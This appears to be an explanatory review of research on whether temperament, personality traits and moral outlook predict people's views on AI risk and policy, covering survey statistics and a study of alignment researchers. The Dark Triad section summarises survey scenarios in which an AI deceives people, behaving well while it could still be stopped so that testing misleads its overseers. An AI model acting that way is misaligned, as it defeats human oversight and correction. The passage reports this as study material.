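# Do temperament and personality predict positions in AI risk and ethics debates?

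## What does it mean for temperament to predict a view about AI?

People who follow artificial intelligence closely disagree about whether it could cause a catastrophe and how fast companies should develop it. Differences in knowledge explain part of this disagreement. Temperament, a person's stable tendencies in emotion, attention and reaction, may explain another part. The idea that temperament shapes abstract beliefs predates AI. In *Pragmatism* (1907), the American psychologist and philosopher William James described the history of philosophy as largely "a certain clash of human temperaments".

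James thought that philosophers want a universe that suits their temperament and believe whichever description of it does. He said they give only impersonal reasons in public because nobody recognises temperament as a reason. He sorted thinkers into the tender-minded (guided by principles, optimistic, religious) and the tough-minded (guided by facts, pessimistic, sceptical), and said each camp had a low opinion of the other. He admitted that the sketch was crude, and he meant it for people of very marked temperament, such as Plato and Hegel. James had no measurements, but Yaden and Anderson later collected some from 314 philosophers for *The psychology of philosophy* and found little sign that personality predicted their views.

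The question matters most where evidence can't yet settle a dispute. An optimistic engineer may expect too much of a bridge, but whether the bridge stands will settle the matter. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so anyone estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects) has to rely on analogies, long arguments and a sense of which arguments are strong. Temperament could influence all of these. If it does, two people can read the same papers and still disagree, and more papers may not help much. The average opinion of experts would also depend partly on what sort of person becomes an expert.

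### Probability, valuation and policy

A position on AI risk usually combines an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, a judgment about how bad or good the outcomes would be, and a policy preference, such as pausing, regulating or accelerating AI development.

A toy calculation shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that fast development adds an amount d to the probability of catastrophe. Let L be how bad the catastrophe would be, and B how good it would be to have AI's benefits sooner. Someone who simply weighs expected losses against expected gains will favour slowing down when d × L is greater than B. Take three such people:

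- Ana thinks speed adds 2 percentage points of risk and that the loss would be 100 times the benefit. Her product is 2B, so she wants to slow down.
- Ben also says 2 points, but puts the loss at 20 times the benefit. His product is 0.4B, so he wants to go faster.
- Chen says 0.2 points, a tenth of the others' figure, and puts the loss at 1,000 times the benefit because he counts many future generations. His product is 2B, and he sides with Ana.

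Ana and Ben agree about the probability but disagree about policy, while Ana and Chen agree about policy but disagree about the probability. Real people don't have to reason this way. Someone can oppose a government ban on principle, or because they think it is unenforceable, whatever the values of d, L and B.

A trait could affect any of these judgments. An anxious person might think catastrophe more probable. A person who cares equally about everyone, including people not yet born, might judge the loss to be greater. Dislike of state control might affect only the judgment about policy. These are conjectures, but they show why the wording of a survey question matters. People may call themselves "concerned" about AI because they think disaster is likely, or because they think it is unlikely but would be immense. Support for a pause also depends on views about governments. A trait's effects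 can even cancel out. If openness to new ideas made both utopia and ruin seem more plausible, it might not correlate with policy views even though it influenced two of the judgments behind them.

### The questionnaires

Most research on personality uses the Big Five, a model with five broad traits. Respondents rate how well short descriptions fit them. In the ten-item version that Yaden and Anderson used, "has an active imagination" counts toward openness, "does a thorough job" toward conscientiousness, "is outgoing" toward extraversion, "is generally trusting" toward agreeableness, and "gets nervous easily" toward neuroticism. Each trait combines several narrower ones. Conscientiousness, for instance, includes order, self-discipline, ambition and careful deliberation, and two items per trait can't cover all of these.

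Risk attitude is how willing a person is to accept a chance of loss for a chance of gain. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate their general willingness to take risks, or to choose between options such as $45 for certain and a coin toss for $100. Someone who takes the $45 is risk-averse, but agrees with someone who chooses the toss that the coin is fair. Similarly, two people could agree that AI has a 5% chance of causing disaster and still disagree about whether the potential benefits justify the risk.

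Moral foundations questionnaires cover the concerns behind moral judgment. The original theory had five foundations (care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity), and other researchers later added liberty. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, gave the items to 428 British voters and found that the answers fell into only three usable clusters:

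| Factor | Sample item |
|---|---|
| Traditionalism | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" |
| Compassion | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (rated for its relevance to moral decisions) |
| Liberty | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives" |

A second sample of 322 broadly confirmed the structure. Choosing three factors involved some judgment, since one of the researchers' statistical tests pointed to five and they preferred the simpler set. The liberty item also illustrates a recurring problem with moral scales. People who agree with it will tend to oppose a government-enforced pause on AI almost by definition, so a correlation between the two is partly a correlation between one political opinion and another. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which scores impartial concern for everyone separately from willingness to harm some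 people for a better result, also measures moral outlook more than temperament in the narrow sense.

### How large is a correlation?

Researchers usually report the link between a trait and a view as a correlation, r. It runs from -1 (one measure falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.20 means they share 4% and an r of 0.40 means they share 16%.

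Yaden and Anderson list some everyday correlations for comparison: about 0.14 for ibuprofen and pain relief, 0.23 for alcohol and aggressive behaviour, and 0.40 for height and weight in adults. An old rule of thumb in psychology treats 0.1 as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large. Newer guidelines put these cutoffs at 0.11, 0.19 and 0.29.

We can also interpret the correlation by splitting people at the midpoint on both measures. If both measures are bell-shaped and r is 0.20, a person in the more anxious half of a population has about a 56% chance of being in the half more worried about AI, compared with 50% if there were no link. So a correlation of 0.20 can be real, and interesting across thousands of people, but almost useless for guessing what any one of them thinks.

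### Why a real link can look small

Every questionnaire score is part signal and part noise, such as a passing mood or a misread question. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the signal, from 0 to 1. Random noise leaves the underlying relation between two traits untouched, but it spreads out the scores on both. To compute r, researchers divide the joint movement of the two measures by their spreads, so noise makes r smaller. The standard correction reverses this:

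true r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If a short personality scale with reliability 0.5 and an opinion measure with reliability 0.8 have an observed correlation of 0.20, the correlation corrected for measurement error is about 0.32. This is 0.20 divided by the square root of 0.5 × 0.8, which is about 0.63. The correction raises the shared variation from 4% to 10%.

Some moral scales have been much noisier than that. Harper and Rhodes report reliabilities of 0.88 for traditionalism, 0.76 for compassion and 0.72 for liberty, but they cite earlier studies in which the loyalty scale's reliability was as low as 0.24. A reliability of 0.24 would cut any correlation roughly in half, even if the other measure had no noise.

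The correction increases the uncertainty along with the estimate. With 125 respondents, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.20 runs from about 0.03 to 0.36. After correction, it runs from about 0.04 to 0.57, or from negligible to very large.

Bakker and Lelkes (2018), in *Selling Ourselves Short?*, isolated the effect of a scale's length using an 18-item measure of need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking. In an experiment with 883 Americans, they varied which party supposedly backed a ban on food irradiation and estimated how much need for cognition changed the party label's influence. They repeated the estimate with every subset of the 18 items, 262,143 in all. A typical two-item subset gave an effect about 2.5 times smaller than the full scale did. Four items recovered about three quarters of the effect, and nine items about 90%. A Dutch experiment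 with about 4,500 people produced a very similar pattern.

Bakker and Lelkes compared two Big Five questionnaires in a sample of 1,419 Dutch adults: the ten-item scale that Yaden and Anderson later gave to philosophers, and a 50-item one. The links between conscientiousness and conservatism were 1.5 to 2 times larger on the long scale. Agreeableness had a weak negative link with economic conservatism on the short scale and one about three times as large on the long scale. The link between extraversion and economic conservatism went from slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero on the short scale to clearly positive on the long one. Short scales can also overstate a link, as with openness, which had a small link with economic views on the short scale and none on the long one. The two questionnaires differ in wording as well as length, so these differences can't all be attributed to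 length. But random noise alone shouldn't reverse the sign of a link. A more likely explanation is that the short scale's two items per trait are too narrow. They may capture only one part of the trait, and that part may relate to politics differently from the rest. The correction formula adjusts for noise but not for this narrowness.

Range restriction is a separate problem, and it affects studies of specialists more than studies of the public. If nearly everyone in a group is high in openness, a study of that group will understate how well openness predicts opinions, just as a study of professional basketball players would understate the value of height. Suppose the correlation between openness and an opinion is 0.30 in the general population, and openness scores in the specialist group spread only half as widely. Within the group, the correlation falls to about 0.16. Correlations also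 shrink when the opinions barely vary. For example, few alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, are likely to think the problem is imaginary.

Sample size also limits which links a study can detect. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a link that really exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. A study of 125 people has that much power only for correlations of about 0.25 or more, and with 22 people the threshold rises to about 0.57, which is larger than the correlation between height and weight. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 takes about 195 people, and detecting one of 0.10 takes nearly 800. Measurement noise increases the number of people needed. If the true correlation is 0.32, a study with perfect scales would need only about 75 people, but one whose scales shrink the correlation to 0.20 would need about 195.

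If a study of a few dozen experts finds no link between temperament and their views, that is weak evidence that no link exists. A positive result from so few people is also suspect. In a sample of 22, a correlation has to reach about 0.42 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.20, every significant result in the expected direction will be at least double that. Comparing five traits with ten opinions takes 50 tests, and two or three of them should come out "significant" by chance.

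### Four ways to link a trait and a view

Even a large and solid correlation is open to several explanations, which have quite different consequences for how much anyone should trust the view.

The simplest explanation is that the trait causes the view. A person who feels dread easily reads about machines escaping human control, pictures it vividly, and judges it more likely. If traits cause views this way, traits measured early should predict opinions formed much later. Views about AI catastrophe are too new for anyone to have followed them over such a span, but researchers have tested the idea on political views. In PsyPost's *Childhood personality might not predict political ideology in adulthood, new findings suggest*, the political scientist Bert Bakker summarizes two large British studies with 13,822 participants, which found no consistent association between personality at five, seven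 or eleven and political ideology in adulthood. A few earlier studies did find a link, and a child's temperament is a weak proxy for an adult's. Still, the finding should lower confidence that adult opinions come directly from early dispositions.

A trait may instead draw people into a community that teaches the view. James thought that most people have no strong intellectual temperament and end by "taking up with the beliefs of the most impressive philosopher in our neighborhood". A curious student might join a university group devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and learn the arguments for AI risk there. At another university, the same curiosity might lead the student to a circle of start-up founders who want to build faster. Curiosity would explain why the student joined either group, but the opinion would come from the group. If so,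 a trait should predict who joins a community but rather little about how views differ among its members. Range restriction produces the same pattern, so a weak correlation inside a community isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A third factor may also influence both the trait and the view. Suppose women score higher than men on neuroticism, and are more worried about AI for reasons unrelated to neuroticism. Neuroticism and worry will then correlate in a mixed sample, but not among women alone or men alone. Researchers usually adjust for such factors statistically, as Bakker and Lelkes did for sex, age, education and income, but they can adjust only for factors they measured. Adjusting for profession or community is riskier, because if the trait led people into that profession or community, the adjustment removes part of the trait's effect.

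Finally, holding a view may change how people describe their own personality. Bakker, Lelkes and Malka (2021), in *Reconsidering the Link Between Self-Reported Personality Traits and Political Preferences*, suggest that people may pick up the habits of those who share their politics, or describe themselves to fit the stereotype of their own side. To test the direction of influence, they used surveys in which the same people were questioned three times, over 11 years in the Netherlands, five in Germany and four in the United States. They estimated whether earlier traits predicted later politics, controlling for earlier politics, and then whether earlier politics predicted later traits, controlling for earlier traits. Both effects were small and about the same size.

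Panel data like these can't rule out an unmeasured cause, so Bakker and colleagues added two experiments. Respondents had stated their political preferences in an earlier survey. In a later one, some of them saw a subtle reminder of politics before the personality questions, and they described their personalities in ways that fitted their earlier politics more closely. The reminder can hardly have changed anyone's personality, so it changed how people described themselves. Politics may influence moral foundations even more. Harper and Rhodes cite Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), who concluded that political orientations are more stable over time than moral foundations and more likely to produce them than to result from them.

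Applying this to AI requires only a small inference. Someone who has spent years among people who value open-mindedness and concern for the far future already has an idea of what a person with their views is like. If a survey asks about extinction before personality, they may describe themselves to fit that idea, so some of the correlation may come from the order of the questions.

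## Does personality predict how the public sees AI?

Most psychologists who study personality and AI measure how much people like the technology, worry about it and want to use it. Personality predicts these general attitudes, usually weakly, but the relevant traits vary between studies. Only a few researchers have studied views on anything close to an AI catastrophe.

In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) first built a questionnaire, the ATTARI-12. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 5, half of them favourable to AI and half unfavourable. The items, listed in *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians*, include "AI will make this world a better place", "I am afraid of AI" and "I prefer technologies that do not feature AI". The scale is reliable (above 0.9 in the American samples), and when 150 German students answered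 it twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80. People seem to have a fairly settled attitude to AI that personality could predict.

For the personality study, Stein and colleagues recruited 298 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About two thirds were men and more than two thirds had a degree. Participants filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, long enough to avoid the worst problems of the ten-item scales. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, expecting open, extraverted and agreeable people to like AI more, and conscientious and neurotic people to like it less.

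Only the prediction about agreeableness held up. With age, sex and the other four traits held constant, someone one standard deviation above the average in agreeableness scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on the attitude scale, or about a quarter of a point out of five (standardised beta = 0.29).

The researchers added their predictors in steps. Age and sex explained 2% of the variation in attitudes, and the Big Five added another 8 percentage points. The Dark Triad, three antisocial traits (Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism), added less than one point. Conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect that hidden forces run events, was entered last and added four points. In the full model, conspiracy mentality had a beta of -0.22, age -0.17 and agreeableness 0.27. Openness had a beta of 0.11, which was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065, against the usual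 cutoff of 0.05). The eleven predictors together explained 14% of the variation. With that many predictors and a sample of 298, some of this is due to chance, and the standard adjustment lowers the figure to about 11%.

Stein and colleagues think that trust explains both personality findings. Agreeable people tend to trust others, and most people have to take AI companies' intentions on trust. Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, found a similar pattern with their own scale. People who distrusted corporations had more negative attitudes to AI, while people who trusted others in general had more positive views of its benefits. If trust is the explanation, the link with agreeableness may reflect how people see the companies more than how they see the technology. Distrust isn't always a matter of personality, either. A well-informed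 person could easily agree with one item on the conspiracy scale, which states that many important things happen that the public never hears about.

### The same traits in other countries

A much larger Japanese survey points to different traits. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025), in *GAAIS-J*, gave 3,689 adults a translation of Schepman and Rodway's scale in March 2025. The scale scores positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. Positive attitudes correlated at 0.30 with both openness and conscientiousness, 0.21 with agreeableness and -0.17 with neuroticism. The result for conscientiousness contradicts Stein and colleagues' prediction that conscientious people would like AI less because they would find it hard to understand or anticipate.

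In Poland, personality was only weakly related to views of AI. Talik (2026), in *The mediating role of positive orientation in the relationship between personality traits*, analysed a December 2023 survey in which 922 adults rated four statements about AI's effect on their lives, their work and humanity. Neuroticism was the only Big Five trait with a statistically significant correlation with the total score, and it was just -0.11. Positive orientation, a mixture of self-esteem, optimism and satisfaction with life, had a slightly stronger correlation of 0.15.

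Talik then tested whether positive orientation explains the link between personality and attitudes. In the model for neuroticism, each extra point of neuroticism went with 0.71 points less positive orientation, and each extra point of positive orientation went with 0.25 points more favour towards AI. Multiplying the two gives about -0.18, which is half of neuroticism's total link of -0.35. Talik concludes that positive orientation accounts for the link completely. That is too strong, since the other half remained in the estimate and the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero. Talik also measured everything at the same time, so the data can't show that neuroticism worsens people's outlook, which then affects their view of AI. A simpler reading is that people who feel good about life tend to feel slightly better about AI too.

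The link between agreeableness and attitudes toward AI reverses among nursing students. In *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence*, Salem, El-Gazar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 218 students at three Saudi universities, using the full GAAIS and the same 44-item personality questionnaire as Stein and colleagues. Agreeableness correlated at 0.49 with negative attitudes. It was still the strongest predictor of those attitudes (beta 0.37) when conscientiousness and neuroticism were included, and the three traits together explained 29% of the variation. Openness correlated at 0.50 with positive attitudes. These links are far stronger than those in the American, Japanese and Polish samples. The method may have inflated them slightly, because the researchers used a stepwise procedure to select from traits that were already significant in the same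 data.

*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* surveyed 253 students in China. Agreeableness correlated with positive attitudes toward AI (0.19) and more strongly with negative ones (0.33).

The table gives the correlations from all five studies. "n.s." means that the researchers found no statistically significant link.

| Study | Respondents | Attitude score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
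|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 US adults | Overall | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.22 | -0.07 |
| Talik | 922 Polish adults | Overall | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 | -0.03 | -0.11 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 3,689 Japanese adults | Positive half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | -0.17 |
| | | Negative half | -0.19 | -0.23 | -0.02 | -0.22 | 0.14 |
| Salem and colleagues | 218 Saudi nursing students | Positive half | 0.50 | n.s. | n.s. | -0.15 | -0.14 |
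| | | Negative half | n.s. | 0.32 | n.s. | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* | 253 Chinese medical students | Positive | 0.37 | -0.21 | -0.03 | 0.19 | -0.04 |
| | | Negative | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.33 | -0.26 |

Openness is the most consistent predictor of favourable attitudes to AI. The correlation is positive in every sample, though it ranges from 0.06 to 0.50. Extraversion hardly predicts attitudes in any sample. The results for agreeableness and conscientiousness are harder to explain.

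### Why the signs conflict

Some of the conflict may come from differences in scoring. Schepman and Rodway score both the positive and negative subscales of the GAAIS so that a higher number means a better opinion of AI. Salem and colleagues state that they scored the negative subscale the other way, so that a higher number means a worse opinion. Their results are consistent with this, since neurotic students scored higher on that subscale.

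The Japanese results are harder to interpret because it is unclear which way the negative half of the scale was scored. Yamaguchi and colleagues treat a high score on that half as a worse opinion of AI, and most of their figures make sense that way. But the same score correlates at -0.37 with distrust of AI, which would mean that people with a worse opinion of AI distrust it less. Under Schepman and Rodway's scoring, a high score means a better opinion, which fits the distrust figure. But then neurotic people would worry less about AI than calm people, and frequent users would worry slightly more than others. This uncertainty doesn't affect the correlations with the positive half, including the two of 0.30.

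The Chinese figures raise the same doubt. Taken at face value, neurotic medical students had fewer negative attitudes and agreeable ones had more. If a high score on the negative scale meant fewer complaints, agreeable students would be more relaxed about AI and neurotic ones more worried, which would be unsurprising. But the face-value reading could still be right. Talik cites earlier work by Park and Woo in which agreeableness correlated with both positive and negative emotions about AI. Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given, which would raise their scores on both positive and negative scales. Stein and colleagues combined favourable and unfavourable items into a single score partly to cancel out this tendency.

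Scoring can't explain the result for the Saudi nurses, and chance is unlikely to explain it either, since the correlation of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.38 to 0.58. Salem and colleagues suggest that agreeable people worry about what AI will do to the human side of patient care. This is plausible, but in a survey of Chinese pre-clinical students, *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, the more agreeable students were slightly less concerned about a decline in humanistic care. Medical students may see AI as a diagnostic tool while nurses see it as their replacement, but no one has tested this.

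Answers from the general population probably also depend on what people think "AI" means. People who take the ATTARI-12 first read a short description of it. The German version, reproduced in *Hybrid Panels* (2026), describes AI as able to do tasks that usually need human intelligence and, in the extreme case, to let machines perceive, act and learn on their own, much as people do. It also describes AI as something that can be part of a computer, an online platform or a robot. The version of the GAAIS in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) opens with only a statement that the researchers want people's views on artificial intelligence, so one respondent may think of a chatbot and another of a killer robot.

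The choice of survey items can also create a link with personality. One GAAIS item is "For routine transactions, I would rather interact with an AI than with a human." An introvert may agree just to avoid small talk. Schepman and Rodway found that introverts had more positive attitudes to AI overall, but the samples in the table don't show this. They also point out that extraverts tend to like technology that gives them an audience, such as TikTok, while introverts may prefer self-service checkouts. Extraverts' attitudes to "AI" could therefore depend on whether they associate it with socializing or with replacing human contact.

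Statistical controls can also reverse the direction of an association. In the American sample, the raw correlation between neuroticism and liking AI was -0.07, but the coefficient in the full regression was +0.10, though neither was statistically significant. Neurotic people in that sample were also much less agreeable (a correlation of -0.53), and the slight dislike of AI disappeared once the regression held agreeableness constant. In Poland, agreeableness had no clear link with attitudes until Talik held positive orientation constant, and then agreeable people were slightly more negative. Agreeable Poles tended to be more content with life, and contented people liked AI a little more, which had hidden a weak negative link between agreeableness and liking AI.

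Noise from short scales is a less convincing explanation. Talik used a ten-item personality questionnaire whose Polish version has a reliability as low as 0.45 for some traits. Even if agreeableness had that reliability, Talik should have found a correlation of about 0.16 if the true link with attitudes were as strong in Poland as in the American sample, where it is about 0.25 after correcting for noise. Talik instead found -0.03 among 922 people, with a margin of error of about ±0.07, so noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The questionnaire's two agreeableness items may cover too narrow a part of the trait, as Bakker and Lelkes found for political attitudes, or agreeableness may matter less in Poland.

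### The Dark Triad and deceptive machines

A cross-sectional survey of 325 people tested whether the Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism) predict how people see the risks of AI. The survey measured views of two kinds of risk that general attitude scales combine: those from today's narrow AI systems, each built for limited tasks, and those from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to handle most intellectual tasks. Dark Triad traits vary across the ordinary population, and the questionnaires that measure them do not provide clinical diagnoses. In the version that Stein and colleagues used, agreeing that "It's not wise to tell your secrets" counts towards Machiavellianism, "People often say I'm out of control" towards psychopathy, and "Many group activities tend to be dull without me" towards narcissism.

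For narrow AI, participants rated risks that members of the public had named in earlier research. For AGI, they read scenarios based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, in which an AI deceives people and becomes more capable of deception as its intelligence grows. The reasoning is roughly that people will correct or switch off a weak system that misbehaves. A more intelligent system can predict this, so it behaves well for as long as people could still stop it, whatever its real goals are. Its good behaviour during testing is then poor evidence of how it will behave once it is powerful. Participants rated the scenarios' plausibility and estimated their probability. Asking for both is useful because a person can find a story coherent and still think it very unlikely.

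Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted how people perceived the risks of narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five and for what the three dark traits share. The second control matters because Machiavellianism and psychopathy correlated at 0.68 in Stein and colleagues' sample, so a finding about one could easily be a finding about the other. For the deceptive AGI scenarios, the researchers report a link with the Dark Triad among participants who said they knew something about machine learning.

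Projection might explain this. People who manipulate others may find it easy to imagine a machine that does the same, and knowing something about machine learning may make the scenario concrete enough for them to think of the comparison. This is conjecture, and there are simpler explanations. The finding could be a fluke, which is more likely in a subgroup than in a whole sample. Narcissists may also overrate their own knowledge, so sorting people by self-declared expertise would partly sort them by personality.

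Stein and colleagues found that the Dark Triad added almost nothing to their prediction of general attitudes. The two results are compatible because a person can see risks in a technology without disliking it. Stein and colleagues suggest that a Machiavellian person might welcome AI as a tool for manipulation but also fear it as a tool for surveillance. Such a person would report high risks but score near the middle of a scale from aversion to enthusiasm. If this happens with AI risk more widely, general attitude scales will miss some of personality's influence on how people see AI.

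### Liking AI and expecting a catastrophe

The ATTARI-12 has no item about extinction or about slowing AI development. Someone who uses a chatbot every day and thinks AI will cure diseases could also believe it has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. This person would still score high, because they would agree that AI offers solutions to many world problems and would want to use it. A person who finds chatbots useless and annoying would score much lower, even if they thought extinction by AI was a silly idea. The GAAIS comes closer with "AI might take control of people", but that is one of eight negative items, which also include complaints that AI makes mistakes.

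The public seems to separate AI's immediate harms from a threat to humanity's survival. In University of Zurich research reported by Neuroscience News, people distinguished clearly between the two and were more concerned about the immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asks people to name three things that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts them as aware of the risk from AI only if they name AI. For people who never connect AI with extinction, a general attitude to AI may have little to do with that risk.

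The closest study to a direct test of whether personality predicts fear of AI catastrophe is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023. Some participants, chosen at random, first talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. All participants then rated statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world" and completed a ten-item personality questionnaire and scales for loneliness, self-esteem and social skills.

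*P(doom) versus AI optimism* reports that most participants disagreed with the gloomy statements about AI. People high in agreeableness and low in neuroticism tended to have more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact, as did people who were less lonely or more at ease with technology. Stein and colleagues also found the link with agreeableness, and Talik found the one with neuroticism. But no participant had to give a probability, and agreeing that one worries about a takeover partly reflects a general tendency to worry. That tendency is close to the definition of neuroticism, so some of the correlation with neuroticism comes from how the statements were worded.

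*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) is about the tendency to look away from AI's dangers. The researchers thought that risk-averse people might show less of this tendency, but to their surprise it seemed largely independent of risk aversion. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, describes research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent global threats, including AI, or ignore them. Some of those beliefs come from religious prophecy, and they are closer to a worldview than to a temperament because people can learn them.

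Survey researchers already know how to ask the missing questions. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and asked separately about a pause on some AI research, the risk of extinction within 10 and 50 years, and whether AI would do more harm than good. Combining questions like these with a full-length personality questionnaire would directly test whether personality predicts the answers.

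Until someone does, a rough calculation suggests what to expect. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that support for slowing AI development rose by 0.49 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived risk, and support for banning advanced AI by 0.59. The effects of age, income and other demographic differences were small. In the American sample, agreeableness correlated at 0.22 with liking AI. Suppose that liking AI correlates at -0.6 with perceiving it as risky, which is a guess. If agreeableness affects policy views only by making people like AI more, its correlation with support for a slowdown should be about 0.22 × -0.6 × 0.49, or -0.065. Detecting a link that small with the usual 80% power would take almost 1,900 people, and only the Japanese sample in the table is that large.

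The calculation fails if a trait affects beliefs about catastrophe other than through general attitudes toward AI. An anxious person may enjoy using a chatbot and still worry about where the technology is heading. Neuroticism had almost no correlation with general attitudes in the American sample, but that result doesn't show how well it predicts a fear of extinction.

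## Do the traits of alignment researchers and effective altruists predict their positions?

In early 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers about their personality, morals and views on AI. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that the answers about personality and morals predicted the views better than chance. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing whether temperament predicts specialists' positions on AI. But only about 125 people took part, the analysis was exploratory, and the text of the write-up gives no figure for the predictions' accuracy.

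### Recruitment and questions

AE Studio ran a parallel survey of effective altruists who don't do technical alignment work, and about 250 people answered. Nearly all respondents to both surveys came from posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where these communities talk. One of the posts, *Survey for alignment researchers*, advertised a 10-to-15-minute form and offered respondents a personal report comparing them with the rest of the field and a $40 donation to an AI safety organisation of their choice. Alignment researchers qualified for the donation if they had current grant funding, and effective altruists if they spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause.

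Respondents to both questionnaires first gave their demographics and their role in the community. They then completed measures of the Big Five and the three moral foundations, along with shorter scales for traits such as risk-taking, self-control and patience about money. Finally, they rated statements of opinion on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and then guessed how their community as a whole would answer.

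AE Studio's respondents described their own personalities before they gave any opinion on AI, so the opinion questions could not influence those descriptions. Bakker and colleagues found that even a subtle reminder of politics changed how people described their personalities. But the respondents had already answered an invitation addressed to alignment researchers and stated their place in the field, so many probably had a picture of the typical alignment researcher in mind by the time they reached the personality items.

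### What the two groups are like

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the write-up, compares the two samples.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| Men to women | about 9 to 1 | about 2 to 1 |
| Age of the majority | under 30 | over 30 |
| Politically progressive | about 55% | about 80% |
| Self-described conservatives | 4 people | 2 people |
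| Traditionalism | low | low |
| Compassion | high | higher |
| Liberty | leans slightly towards | leans slightly away |
| Strong risk-takers | under 15% | under 15% |

The differences in compassion and liberty are both highly significant. The alignment sample has far more men and fewer progressives, and the liberty scale includes questions about government interference, so sex and politics, rather than temperament, could account for some of these differences. Effective altruists also scored higher than alignment researchers on agreeableness and conscientiousness.

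"Strong risk-takers" are people who averaged at least 4 out of 5 on a scale of general willingness to take risks. Most respondents were near the middle, leaning slightly towards caution. A cautious person might want to slow AI down, but might also be wary of drastic policies, so the score alone doesn't imply a position.

Berg and colleagues also compared alignment researchers with the general population and found the researchers more neurotic, open, conscientious and extraverted. They suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to AI safety. The comparison is weak because the general-population sample came from the paper that validated the personality scales and, as staff at Rethink Priorities later pointed out, seems to consist only of Brazilians. The alignment researchers were mostly young, male users of an English-language forum, so the differences could come from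 age, sex, language or culture.

An older and larger dataset conflicts with AE Studio's finding that the effective altruists in its sample were more neurotic than the public. About 1,500 people answered ten Big Five items in the 2018 EA Survey, a regular survey of the movement, and Rethink Priorities compared them with members of the public of the same age and sex. Male effective altruists in their twenties and thirties were less neurotic than other men, by a little under 0.4 standard deviations. This comparison is also imperfect, because its norms come from an online study of musical taste, but it at least adjusts for age and sex. I would not put much weight on the idea that the community is unusually anxious.

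### From trait scores to predicted positions

The main analysis is in an appendix. Berg and colleagues used each researcher's trait scores to predict whether that person agreed with various statements about alignment. They made the predictions with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method built from many decision trees.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the scores. The computer might first split people at a score of 3.5 on liberty, because that separates supporters of a pause from the rest better than any other split it tried. It then splits each group again, perhaps on neuroticism, and continues until the groups are small or nearly unanimous. To predict a new person's view, it uses their scores to place them in one of the final groups and predicts that group's majority view.

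A single decision tree fits the quirks of its data too closely. A random forest combines hundreds of trees, each built on a random resample of the respondents, with only a few randomly selected traits considered at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and the forest's prediction is their majority vote.

Berg and colleagues also used balanced class weights so that the forest wouldn't simply predict the more common answer. Suppose 80 of 125 researchers support a pause and 45 don't. A forest that ignored every trait and always predicted "supports" would be right 64% of the time. Balancing gives each researcher a weight equal to the total divided by the number of groups times the size of their group, so a supporter counts as 125 / (2 × 80), or 0.78, and a non-supporter as 125 / (2 × 45), or 1.39. Both groups then have the same total weight, so always predicting one answer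 has no advantage.

The predictions were "significantly above chance level". The write-up plots the accuracy for each statement against chance, but neither its text nor the description of AE Studio's repository, *Alignment survey dashboard*, gives accuracy figures. AE Studio has made the anonymised answers and the code public, so anyone can rerun the analysis.

Without the numbers, we can still roughly estimate what "above chance" might mean. If there are two possible answers, chance is 50%, and the forest predicted each of the 125 people's views without having seen that person's opinion, luck alone would keep its accuracy between about 41% and 59% in 95% of cases. An accuracy of 60% would therefore count as significant, and it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between the view and all the traits combined, or about 10% of the variation. The true accuracy could be much higher, but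 we can't infer that from the word "significantly".

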